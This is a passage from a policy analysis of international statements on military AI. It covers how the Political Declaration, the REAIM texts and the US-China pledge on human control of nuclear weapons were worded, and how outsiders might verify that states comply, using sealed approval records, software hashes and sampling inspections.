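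Measure F is one of the more exact measures. If a contractor refuses to show a ministry the data on which it trained a system, the ministry's auditors cannot audit the system properly and the endorsing state has not met the measure. But the measure gives no role to anyone outside the state's own defence establishment, so that state's government may be the only one that ever knows. Depp considers the final wording an improvement because the February 2023 draft called only for systems to be auditable, while the November text calls for them to be transparent as well. However, the November text also limits the auditing to the state's own defence establishment, whereas the draft had not specified whose auditors it meant.

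Measure C calls for senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, but not their use. A minister might approve a drone to defend a naval base, and a local commander might later send it to hunt vehicles in a city. Measure C does not require anyone senior to consider the commander's decision. For use, Steene and Jenks point to measures B, E and G, which call for appropriate steps, appropriate care and sufficient training. Under measure H, endorsers undertake to define a system's uses and design it for them, but not to limit it to them.

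Measure H may also be hard to meet for general-purpose models, because an endorser that gave one to its staff officers would struggle to list explicit, well-defined uses for it. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, note that China's armed forces adapted a public language model from the American company Meta for intelligence analysis and decision support. China has not endorsed the Declaration.

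### What changed between February and November 2023

Several of these gaps appeared during the negotiations. Under the February draft, as reproduced by Inside Unmanned Systems, states were to take "effective" steps to ensure that they would "only" use military AI lawfully. The final text, from November, replaces "effective" with "appropriate" and drops "only". It also drops "all" from the draft's commitment that senior officials would oversee "all" high-consequence systems. States were to publish their principles under the draft, but endorsers now promise to release "appropriate information". The draft also required states to build systems that operators could switch off, while the final text mentions deactivation only as an example of a safeguard.

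The draft also called for personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The November text drops the phrase, so no measure directly requires a person to judge a use of force. Measure G comes nearest, because it calls for training that enables people to make such judgements. The introduction also became looser, with the measures applying "across the life cycle" of a system in February but "at relevant stages" of it in November.

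Depp regarded every change except the loss of the nuclear clause as an improvement or very minor. He has a point about some, such as the new reference to automation bias, and most of the others are small individually. But "all", "only" and "publish" were among the few words in the draft that would have let a reader identify a definite breach, and the negotiators removed all three. They also gained more than thirty endorsements, though it is hard to say how many governments would have refused the firmer wording.

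### The REAIM texts and the Lima sentence

In the REAIM documents, the supporters mostly invite others to act instead of promising to act themselves. The next table covers the main operative paragraphs of the Dutch government's Call to Action and REAIM's 2024 Blueprint and 2026 Pathways. It ends with the Lima sentence, as worded in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

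| Paragraph | Who must act | Act | Threshold | Fact that would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, 6 | Signatories | Work to keep humans responsible for decisions | "Work to ensure" | None |
| Call to Action, 10 | Unstated | Handle data lawfully and control its quality | "Adequate" | No data controls exist |
| Call to Action, 12 and 13 | Signatories | Acknowledge the need for safeguards, oversight and training | "Appropriate", "sufficiently" | None |
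| Call to Action, 19 | States | Develop national strategies and principles | None | None; a state may decline |
| Blueprint, 5 | Unstated | Maintain human control and involvement in nuclear decisions | "Critical" actions | A machine performs a critical action alone |
| Blueprint, 9(c) | Humans | Remain responsible for the effects of AI | "Never" transfer responsibility to machines | A government blames the software and holds no person responsible |
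| Blueprint, 9(e) | Unstated | Keep humans involved | "Appropriate" | No human has any part |
| Blueprint, 10 and 11 | Supporters | Discuss further measures; encourage legal reviews and confidence-building | None | A supporter refuses all further talks |
| Pathways, 12 | Unstated | Use decision support to assist human judgement, not replace it | "Appropriate" involvement | Software decides and no person exercises judgement |
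| Pathways, 14 and 15 | States and others | Consider risk assessments; promote testing | "Consider", "promote" | None |
| Pathways, 16 | States | Review the legality of AI-enabled weapons | Existing obligations and national rules | A weapon enters service without a review those rules require |
| Pathways, 18 | States and others | Keep audit trails and report incidents | None | A system has no records |
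| Pathways, 21 | States | Encourage the appointment of a coordinating official | "Encourage" | None |
| Pathways, 23 | States | Share information; consider visits and crisis communication | "Voluntary", "as appropriate" | None |
| Lima sentence | China and the United States | Maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | "Control", with no definition | A machine makes the decision |

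Paragraph 18 of the Pathways comes closest to a rule. It has a firm verb, a definite act and no qualifier, so a weapon that kept no records would plainly fail it. Paragraph 16 is almost as firm, but it depends on obligations a state already has. The parties to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons anyway, and a state outside that protocol could say that nothing requires it to. Both paragraphs also invite states to act without committing them to do so.

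Other paragraphs describe acts that are easy to observe but use weak verbs. Anyone could find out whether a ministry has appointed a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but paragraph 21 only encourages the appointment. Paragraph 9(c) of the Blueprint uses the strongest word in any of these documents, "never", but only to rule out transferring responsibility to a machine. An army could therefore automate every strike and still comply, as long as a named general accepted responsibility.

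Under paragraph 9(f) of the Blueprint, the relevant personnel should be able to adequately "understand, explain, trace and trust" what an AI system produces. Without the word "adequately", a ministry that took this principle literally would have to keep many modern systems out of service, because even the developers of a large neural network often cannot explain a particular output. The paragraph also states that work on explainability must continue.

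Vague wording also lets readers find more in a text than its supporters accepted. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its background page for the A Coruña summit, says the Blueprint contains principles to ensure "meaningful human control". The Blueprint does not contain that phrase, which campaigners for a treaty often use. Its supporters accepted only "appropriate human involvement", so if the Spanish summary were quoted against a government, it could fairly say it had agreed to something weaker.

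More concrete wording may reduce the number of signatures. ThePrint reported that 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the Pathways on the day, and cited UNIDIR researcher Yasmin Afina as saying that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. RSIS counted 40 endorsements later that month, compared with more than 60 for the Blueprint, but it also mentioned the summit's long delay and worsening US-European relations. Given these other causes, the drop is only weak evidence that concrete wording deters governments from signing.

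### The disappearing nuclear clause

In their 2022 paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, the United States, Britain and France wrote that "we will maintain" human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. The February 2023 draft of the Political Declaration made this a general norm with the words "States should maintain". It was the second of the draft's twelve points, and the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called it a central proposal. The November version has no clause on nuclear weapons.

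The clause returned in the 2024 Blueprint and covered the same actions, but it no longer specified who had to maintain human control. Two years earlier, it had been a promise by three nuclear powers about their own conduct. In the Blueprint, the supporters only invite everyone to emphasise that it is "especially crucial to maintain" human control. The 2026 Pathways omit the clause again.

Depp blamed the first removal on the reluctance of non-nuclear states. Su and colleagues give a more diplomatic account, in which American consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". Their account leaves open whether the allies disliked the wording or the whole subject.

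The second removal is harder to explain, and the Pathways give no reason for it. RSIS found the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That explains well why governments ignored the Global Commission's call for a binding agreement, but it is less convincing for a voluntary clause that four of those states (the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan) had accepted 17 months earlier. The General Assembly's divided vote on AI and nuclear command, two months before the A Coruña summit, may have contributed, since a host seeking signatures had reason to avoid reopening the argument.

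The omission does not cancel the earlier clause on nuclear weapons. The Pathways build on the Blueprint, and their paragraph 26 invites governments to make their industries aware of the principles in both previous REAIM documents. But a state that endorsed only the Pathways has not accepted any provision on nuclear weapons.

### What "human control" covers

The Lima sentence covers only one step in a nuclear strike, the leader's decision. Before that decision, sensors and analysts warn of an attack, planners choose targets, and staff present options. Crews then transmit and carry out the order, and a missile or other vehicle delivers the warhead.

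The omission of warning matters most for a country that might launch before enemy warheads land. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites a retired colonel of China's rocket force who put his country's reaction time at "within a few minutes". With so little time, a leader has almost nothing to go on except the warning, so software that produced the warning could largely determine the decision.

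Targeting advice can have a similar effect. In the United States, military commands nominate, vet and select the targets for nuclear weapons long before any crisis. Software could take over much of this work. A president choosing between three prepared options would still control the decision, but not which targets were on the list. The sentence also doesn't cover delivery. Russia's Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean. If a president ordered its launch, the decision would be human even if nobody could recall the torpedo or knew what route it would take.

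Su, Wan and colleagues point out that countries also understand the word "control" differently. Some may mean a human "in the loop", without whose action nothing happens, and others a human "on the loop", who supervises the machine and can intervene. If being able to intervene counts as control, a system that launches unless the president cancels within five minutes might comply. A president could also switch on a system that will launch if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital. Most people would call that a breach of the Lima promise, but a government that had built such a system would probably answer that a human made the decision by switching it on.

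The Pentagon's 2022 promise to keep a human "in the loop" is better on some of these points because the phrase rules out a launch that proceeds unless someone stops it. The full wording, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, also covers decisions to "terminate" nuclear use, which the Lima sentence does not mention.

The Blueprint's broader clause also covers warning, advice and launch. Whether it covers a particular program depends on which actions are "critical", and Su, Wan and colleagues found that neither nuclear-armed nor non-nuclear states had fully explained this. Published doctrine gives some clues. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine refers to the receipt of data on ballistic missile launches, so even the early step of judging that data ought to count as critical for Russia. India has said that only its political council can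 authorise nuclear use and that an executive council supplies the political council's information, which suggests that the executive council's work informs the decision. Neither country has endorsed the Blueprint.

Suppose a program filters satellite data before any analyst sees it. If the filtering is a critical action and "control" means that a person does the work, a state that uses the program is in breach. Several nuclear powers might then be breaking the rule already, since the commander of US nuclear forces has called AI integral to his command's work. If the filtering is not critical, or if having an analyst read the output counts as control, the clause adds little to the Lima sentence on warning. A government can choose whichever reading suits it. The Lima sentence covers much less, but a machine launch with no human decision at any stage would clearly break it.

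According to Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a meeting held by an international organisation of scientists, decision-makers have meaningful control only if they understand the system, can challenge its output, have access to independent assessments, and keep the time and authority to reject its advice. These conditions would help to expose a president who merely approves what the system recommends. Negotiators could turn some of them into rules, for example by requiring officers to compare every alert with a second, independent sensor before it reaches a president, but it would be much harder to test whether a president understands the system.

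A total ban would avoid most of these questions. *Responsible by Design*, the UN disarmament office's account of a conversation with REAIM's Global Commission, lists keeping AI out of nuclear decision-making among the commission's red lines. That is simpler than "human control", but it would require governments to remove tools that some already value, including software that might catch a false alarm. Su and colleagues suggest something between a general principle and a total ban. Nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control, then name the systems where AI worries them most and set technical red lines for each. A list would identify which systems are covered, which the word "critical" does not, but governments would have to discuss equipment they prefer to keep secret to draw it up.

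### Measure C as a testable rule

Measure C of the Political Declaration would be a good clause to redraft, because the Pentagon's own reviews of autonomous weapons are already stricter. A testable rule based on its review before fielding might read:

> No state shall field a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, or software that proposes people as targets, until a deputy defence minister or more senior official has signed and dated an approval. The approval shall list the permitted types of target and areas of use. Any use outside that list requires a new approval. The state shall keep every approval for twenty years.

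The rule specifies the rank of the official who must sign, the systems that need a signature, and the record that would prove a breach, so nobody needs to decide whether the oversight was appropriate. A state has broken the rule if its army used a weapon in March and the approval is dated May, or if a commander sends a drone approved for a naval base into a city.

A government that accepted this rule could no longer decide for itself which systems have high consequences. Under measure C, a ministry can say that software which only suggests targets does not qualify because an officer makes the final choice, but the new rule covers such software by name. Ministers would also lose some protection from blame, because after a disastrous strike a court or parliament could ask for the approval and would know whom to question.

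The rule's main drawback would be that it slows armies down. An army that finds a new kind of enemy vehicle at the front may want its drones to attack it the same week, but its commanders would have to wait for a signature from the capital. Drafters could let a general approve urgent changes for 48 hours, but a careless government might then treat every change as urgent. The United States would have to change less than most countries, since its officials already carry out similar reviews, but it would lose the freedom to rewrite its own directive whenever it liked.

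No state would have to give up a weapon, because the official could approve every system. Campaigners for a treaty would find that far too permissive. They could fix it by adding a sentence that lists the targets no official may approve, starting with people. That sentence would be as easy to test as the rest of the rule, but the military powers would find it much harder to accept.

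## Whether outsiders could check compliance

The redrafted measure C would require a senior official to sign an approval before a new weapon goes into service. A rival government could know this rule and still not know whether anyone had signed, because the other country's ministry would keep the approvals in its own files. Precise wording lets governments agree on what would count as a breach, but they would still need evidence that one had occurred. With military AI, most of that evidence is on computers belonging to the country under suspicion.

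Arms control has never required certainty about compliance. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) cites a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, under which checks are good enough if they would expose any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator its benefit. A few undetected breaches may then not matter much, since one unapproved drone strike, for example, won't decide a war. But a single automated nuclear launch could start one, so checks on the nuclear pledge have to meet a far stricter standard.

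### Why software is hard to check

Satellites can detect missile silos and submarine construction, and much of nuclear arms control depended on this. But a drone that needs an operator's permission to fire can look identical to one that doesn't, because both may carry the same camera, processor and radio and differ in a single setting.

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) considered weapons that can already find, track and rank targets and need a human only for the final "go". They wrote that making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. Although they were writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which favours a ban, they judged it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option.

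Inspectors who were allowed to read the code would often be unable to predict the weapon's behaviour from it, since even a neural network's developers struggle to explain its output. The army could also install different software across a whole fleet the day after the inspectors left. Armies that comply update their software routinely too, so a change by itself would not prove a violation.

Inspection also gives away secrets. Code that reveals whether a drone can fire by itself may also reveal how it recognises a tank, and therefore how to disguise one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the same problem affected the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but every visit to check was also an opportunity to spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the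 United States wanted seven. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

Specialists disagree about how much these difficulties rule out. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is actually running, and that a determined state could easily disguise that code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit the military deployment of AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, are more hopeful, although Lin cites them in a note as reaching a similar conclusion. They reject a ban on all military AI as unworkable, but write that verifying limits on particular uses is challenging and "could be achieved" in several ways if states are clear about what they have banned.

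### Declarations, visits and demonstrations

The cheapest method is for states to declare what they have. Gubrud and Altmann would require parties to a treaty to declare any banned weapons they already own and to register every remotely operated weapon with an international organisation. A declaration can't prove that it is complete, but it gives intelligence services a specific claim to check. If a state declares 400 armed drones at two bases and a satellite photographs more at a third, other states can ask it to explain the discrepancy.

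Nuclear inspections have already shown the weakness of this method. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) found that the international system for detecting secret bomb programmes, especially before the 1990s, concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In each case, other countries discovered the programme or the government abandoned it before it produced a weapon. That record offers only some reassurance about small drones, because building a bomb takes years and large industrial plants, while drones can be assembled in a garage.

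A state could also invite foreign officers to watch its operators at work, for example with a drone that does not fire until someone presses a button. This would prove that the drone can work that way, but not that the army uses it that way in battle. A demonstration can also mislead, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Their software detected official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. Researchers noticed the discrepancy when they measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

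Visitors can learn more from things that are hard to fake. If a unit has 200 drones and four trained operators, it probably does not intend a person to study every target. The unit could bring in extra operators for a visit, but that would be harder to keep up if visitors came often and at short notice.

### Following the path to the trigger

A drone consists of subsystems for navigation, communications, sensing, firing and so on. Inspectors who only want to know whether software can fire the weapon can ignore most of them and examine those involved in firing. Mittelsteadt thinks the pessimists' mistake is to treat a drone as one block of code that inspectors must read in full or not at all.

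He would divide each weapon into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay closed and which inspectors assume to contain AI. The firing subsystem would be in a verification zone. The drone would fail the inspection if an order to fire could reach that subsystem from a quarantine zone, and pass if the order could come only from a human source, through parts the inspectors had examined.

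Engineers could separate the zones with an air gap, meaning no physical connection between them. They could instead connect the zones through a small checkpoint program, which might let the navigation software pass on a target's coordinates but block any instruction to fire. The program could be short enough for an inspector to read and understand.

This would expose far fewer secrets than a full inspection. But Mittelsteadt accepts that most current weapons don't have this layout, so states would have to build it into new ones, and the checkpoint might slow them down. Someone would also have to check the control station, because an inspector can trace the order to fire back to the drone's receiver but can't tell from the drone whether a person or another program sent the signal.

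If a state refuses to show any software, Mittelsteadt suggests looking for the specialised chips that run AI. If the firing subsystem has no such chip and no connection to one, AI probably doesn't control it. He calls this method blunt because ordinary processors can also run AI, and may be enough for a small drone. The method can also raise a false alarm, since a drone may carry an AI chip only for navigation.

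He proposes recording a hash of the approved code so that inspectors can detect later changes. A hash is a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from a file. The 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis, for example, become 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text would produce a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the text. Inspectors could therefore keep the hash, compute a new one at their next visit and compare the two, without holding a copy of the code.

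Another option is a sensor that picks up the faint electromagnetic radiation a processor gives off and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. In research funded by the Pentagon's research agency, a similar technique detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. Power lines, jamming and ageing circuits can alter the radiation too, so results on a battlefield would probably be worse.

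Both techniques detect change, whether or not the change breaks a rule. An army that retrained its target recognition every week would set off an alarm every week. Hashing only the firing subsystem would trigger fewer alarms, because that part should change less often.

### Limits on what outsiders can see

States can avoid much of this trouble by limiting something visible, even if they are worried about the software. Gubrud and Altmann note that a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be straightforward to verify, because most of them have no room for people. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 took a similar approach. The United States and the Soviet Union were worried about nuclear missiles, but they gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads, so neither side had to establish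 what was inside a particular missile.

Such a rule would also take away weapons to which nobody objected. Having seen the war in Ukraine, few armies would give up all their armed drones to get rid of the autonomous ones. They would lose less under a ban on a narrower class, such as very small drones with explosives. But that ban would be hard to check, because soldiers can make such weapons from civilian drones. In Ukraine they have attached grenades to drones bought in ordinary shops.

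Limits on missions may be more promising. The two navies in the strait could agree to keep armed uncrewed boats at least ten kilometres from each other's warships. Each could check this by radar in real time, without knowing anything about the other's software. The rule would not establish who decides to fire, and a software update could change how the boats behave overnight. But a boat that came too close would be visible before it attacked, which meets Nitze's standard better than most of the alternatives. For navies that want to avoid an accidental battle, this may be a better agreement than a promise of human approval, though it would not help armies that are already fighting.

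### Sealed records of human approval

Gubrud and Altmann gave up on proving that a weapon cannot fire by itself. They propose checking afterwards whether a human ordered a particular attack, using a device they call a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be public. The procedure has five steps:

1. When an operator orders an attack, the control station saves what the operator saw, a video that includes the operator's hands on the controls, the command itself, and codes for the operator and the responsible commander.
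2. A glass box at the station stores a hash of that file and the exact time. The army keeps the file.
3. The station sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs the moment of firing.
4. Inspectors visit periodically to collect the hashes and check that the boxes work.
5. If someone later alleges an illegal attack, the state produces the file, and inspectors test whether it still matches the hash.

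This would stop an army from inventing an approval after a strike went wrong. The two clocks would also show whether the command came before the shot. A spy who stole the international database would get only "strings of gibberish", as Gubrud and Altmann put it. The state could choose which details of the file to reveal to an inquiry.

The glass-box proposal describes its scheme as a conceptual sketch and acknowledges that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command. The boxes also need a working link between the station and the weapon, which jamming often breaks. Above all, a glass box can record only the weapon that carries it.

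Under their scheme, inspectors would ask for a file only when they had evidence of a breach. A treaty could add random checks. Suppose that an army has carried out thousands of strikes, 5 percent of them without human approval, and that inspectors choose 50 sealed records at random. The chance that all 50 are in order is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent, so the inspectors have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one violation. The table gives the same calculation for rarer violations and larger samples.

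| Share of strikes without approval | 50 records | 100 records | 300 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 percent | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1 percent | 5% | 10% | 26% |

Checking a sample of strikes would almost certainly catch an army that regularly let its drones fire on their own, but would probably miss one that did so only in a few decisive battles. The total number of strikes hardly affects the chance of detection, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

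But the calculation assumes that every unapproved strike leaves a record showing that it was unapproved. Suppose that an army carried out 1,000 strikes, 50 of them without approval, and removed the glass boxes from the drones that made those 50. The inspectors would have records of only the 950 approved strikes, so they would find no violation even if they read every one.

If inspectors could instead compile a list of strikes from satellite images, journalists' reports and the enemy's losses, they could pick 50 and ask the army for the file on each. A missing file would count against the army. The chance of detection would return to 92 percent, provided that unapproved strikes were as likely as approved ones to be on the list.

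Honest armies also lose files when a shell hits a control station or a link fails. If 3 percent of files disappear in these ways, an honest army has a 78 percent chance of failing to produce at least one of the 50, so the inspectors would have to tolerate a few missing files. If they objected only when four or more were missing, they would wrongly accuse an honest army about 6 percent of the time, but would catch an army that was hiding a further 5 percent of its files only 57 percent of the time.

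A larger sample would help considerably. If inspectors checked 200 strikes and objected when 11 or more files were missing, they would falsely accuse a compliant state about 4 percent of the time and catch a cheating one 93 percent of the time. Missing records are therefore a serious problem, but they may not prevent verification if outsiders can list enough strikes for themselves.

The method cannot detect nominal approval, because a real person would still have commanded every strike and every record would pass. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, argues that an operator who has to approve a thousand targets in a day is "rubber-stamping" rather than deliberating. Over a 12-hour shift without a break, the operator would have 43 seconds for each target.

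Gubrud and Altmann anticipated this and proposed a strict standard, under which the commander would need enough information to judge whether an attack was lawful without relying on the machine's own assessment or on data it had already processed. The video in the sealed file could show inspectors what was on the screen and for how long. But modern sensors process almost everything they collect, so few armies could meet that standard. A minimum delay would be easier to check but almost useless, because an officer can look at a screen for 30 seconds without thinking. A cap on the number of strikes one operator may approve per hour seems the best of these options, since the files would reveal a breach and a busy unit would need more operators to comply.

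### Intelligence, insiders and inquiries

In another paper, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that inspections and national intelligence together should reveal any banned activity large enough to pose a significant strategic threat. This is partly because, as they say in their 2013 paper, a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing under its own control, and a large test programme is hard to hide. The argument is good for swarms built to destroy an air force, but much weaker for an existing drone that needs only a new setting to operate autonomously. A state at war can also test at the front, where outsiders already expect to see drone attacks.

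Insiders can report violations that satellites can't detect. Gubrud and Altmann would legally require soldiers and citizens to report violations and refuse to take part in them. A programmer who has seen a hidden setting could settle a dispute that years of inspections had not. Western governments got a clearer picture of the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. By then the treaty banning such weapons had been in force for 14 years, so a government that relies on insiders may wait a long time for evidence.

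Campaigners and researchers can do some of the checking. Gubrud and Altmann point to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, a private project that has become the main independent check on compliance with the treaties against those weapons. A similar group could collect reports of drone attacks and compile the list of strikes that inspectors would need for random checks.

After a suspicious attack, investigators could question the unit, ask for the sealed file and examine the wreckage. Software from a captured drone would show what the drone could do but not who chose the target, and a missing file might indicate either guilt or jamming. The accused state would control most of the evidence and, in wartime, might refuse to cooperate. Inquiries usually come too late to meet Nitze's standard for the first breach. They are more useful over repeated incidents, since a state that has lost the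 file after every disputed strike will find it hard to blame jamming.

### The nuclear pledge

Inspectors checking the Lima affirmation would have no nuclear launches to examine. A breach could consist of a single program in one command post that goes unused until a real launch decision. Outsiders could study only the procedures, staffing and design of launch systems, which states guard more closely than almost anything else. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to carry out or enforce the principle of human control.

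Pranay Vaddi, who was the senior arms control official on Biden's National Security Council staff, discussed this problem in the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI*. He said that to make the shared American and Chinese statements into something real, each side would have to understand how the other's military is integrating AI, which is "a well-kept secret". Chris McGuire, another former official in the same discussion, said that AI has to be throughout nuclear command and control because it will greatly improve early warning, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. If he is right, an inspector who found AI in a command post would learn very little without knowing what it was connected to.

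Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association has proposed a rule that would physically disconnect the algorithms that assist early warning and launch systems from launch authority. This is the same idea as Mittelsteadt's air gap, and an inspector can confirm that a cable is missing more easily than check a line of code. A government could show foreign officers a mock-up of a command post, with dummy software, and point to the place where a person has to carry a message across the gap.

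That would show that such a design exists, but not that every real command post follows it or that no second channel bypasses the gap. The visitors would also learn which person or room an enemy should attack to prevent retaliation. Tourists can visit a retired Minuteman missile launch centre in South Dakota and see where two officers had to turn their keys together. Showing foreigners a centre that is still in use would be much harder, and would reveal little about the software at the headquarters that sends the order.

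Procedures might be easier to share than designs. Lin recounts that in November 1979 a training tape got into an operational American warning computer and produced a convincing false attack. He thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic tape imitates everything the sensors would detect. Only someone able to look beyond the sensors could have recognised the error. Two governments could each replay an alarm like this in a simulator, with visitors present, and show where people can stop the process. The host would choose a case that its officers handle well, but the visitors would still learn what the host means by control, which the Lima sentence leaves open.

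The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* proposes voluntary national audits of AI in nuclear command systems and regular technical meetings of the five NPT nuclear powers. The audits could help a government find its own mistakes, but other states would have to take the results on trust.

An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence journal, suggests that states adopt a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. Outsiders could not confirm from the historical record that a state was meeting this limit. The nine nuclear-armed states have had their weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years without an accidental launch. If the risk had been the same throughout, that record would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only an annual risk above about 0.6 percent per state. Confirming an annual ceiling of one in 10,000 this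 way would take about 30,000 combined years without an accidental launch. Outsiders would have to rely on the state's own engineering analysis, which would be secret.

Even complete access might not show whether human control was real because, as Lin points out, a leader can make the decision while knowing only what the software reports. Time pressure makes this worse. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming Indian missile carried a nuclear warhead. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) cites this as a strong incentive for Pakistan to speed up its response with AI. An inspector could confirm that a person made the final decision in those seconds without learning whether that person had time to do anything except approve what the software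 recommended.

Lin proposes that each state restrain itself, which it can do without trusting anyone else. He thinks AI is safer in nuclear work when the stakes are low, when people have time to review its output and can compare it with known facts, and when the rest of the system can carry on without it. Software that predicts which missile parts will wear out does well on most of these criteria, while software that recommends a response to an attack does badly.

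It offers less to countries without nuclear weapons, which can't restrain anyone else's systems. According to *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, these countries argue that the difficulty of verifying how far nuclear states have integrated AI makes everyone less secure. Kimball proposes that nuclear states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools they use in nuclear command and control, and on how they limit the risks. This would not be verification in the strict sense, but a state that had to answer questions every year would find it harder to keep a false account consistent. Such reporting is probably the most that outsiders can expect for now. Between meetings, confidence in the Lima affirmation would rest on intelligence and on the reasonable belief that presidents don't want to let a machine make the decision to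 use nuclear weapons.

### Counting chips and data centres

Limits on developing the most advanced AI would be easier to check in some respects than limits on how armies use it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large installation with power, cooling and fast connections. The chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying rules on such training could be kept no greater than those nuclear arms control had managed before. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes two approaches to "verifiable confidential computing", which would let outsiders check a computation while keeping its contents private.

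Daley describes a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and prohibit undeclared runs above that level. Laboratories and data centres would keep tamper-evident logs. A joint secretariat would compare the logs with inventories of chips and ask for access when the two didn't match. The inventories would give inspectors an independent starting point, as the list of observed strikes would on a battlefield. Chips in a data centre are also easier to count than explosions in a war.

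But Daley is far from confident that it would work. The same data centre may serve companies, spies and the armed forces, so its logs could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. Better tools for analysing data let inspectors detect more cheating from the same logs, but also extract more secrets. A nervous government then releases less information, which leaves its rival with more doubt, and the rival's domestic critics use that doubt to demand more access. The threshold would also go out of date, because better algorithms achieve the same results with less computation and a model can gain new abilities after training by using more computation when it answers a question.

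Control over chips would do little to enforce limits on military use. A small drone doesn't need a data centre to choose a target, and an army could use a lawfully declared model for a forbidden purpose. Even a perfect system of sealed firing records would not reveal to Washington what Chinese laboratories were training.

Lamberth and Scharre argue that concrete steps now, including regular dialogue between competitors about AI in warfare, could improve the chances of AI arms control later. This offers some support for the idea that agreement on human control would still prepare the way for limits on development. But their argument is about contacts and habits, and they do not predict that one agreement will lead to the other.

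Daley writes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. A country that expects a lasting advantage from reaching the most advanced AI first has little reason to tell its rival how close it is. Two presidents who both want to keep the nuclear decision for themselves do share an interest, so their agreement on launch authority is poor evidence that they would agree to monitor AI training.

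Daley recommends a technical precedent, the international Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He wants similar joint tests for AI, in much shorter cycles, before governments commit to fixed positions.

### A test of the inspectors

Joint tests could also settle much of the dispute between Lin and those who think military uses of AI are verifiable. Two governments could fit glass boxes to a unit of drones and run several hundred mock strikes over a few months. In some weeks, chosen secretly, the host's engineers would cheat by any method they liked. They might remove a box, write a program that issues the approvals, change the software after an inspection, or have an officer approve every strike without reviewing it. The visiting inspectors would have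 only the access that both governments would accept in a real agreement. Each week, they would have to say whether the host had cheated.

Daley's conditions for a fair test would apply. The two sides would agree beforehand on what the cheats could do, other scientists would repeat the work, and the results would include margins of error. A second team would try to work out the drones' secrets from everything the inspectors had collected, because no army will allow a method that catches cheats but gives away its target recognition software.

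If the inspectors caught most of the cheating in time to matter, rarely accused an honest unit and learnt little else, Lin would be wrong about this kind of weapon. If they could catch the cheats only by reading all the code, Lin would be right, at least until someone found a better method. The bored officer would probably be the hardest to catch. If no team caught him, negotiators would do better to limit the number of strikes he may approve than to keep improving the boxes.

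To test inspections for the nuclear pledge, engineers could build several versions of a mock command post, some with a hidden connection between the warning computer and the launch system. Foreign inspectors would then look for the connection under the restrictions that a real nuclear power would impose. If they succeeded, governments would know that inspectors could check whether the two systems were connected in a building the host had chosen to show them. Governments would still need their own intelligence to learn whether the host had another command post it hadn't disclosed.

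## Whether states have stood by what they endorsed

No inspectors check whether governments have kept their word on military AI, so any assessment has to rely on public material. Lists of endorsers and votes at the United Nations show fairly well which governments support the voluntary statements. There is much less evidence of what their armed forces then did, and most of it concerns the United States, where Congress and the press ask questions that few other defence ministries have to answer.

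### Endorsements at the three REAIM summits

Support for the REAIM documents has fallen since 2024, and neither the United States nor China endorsed the latest one.

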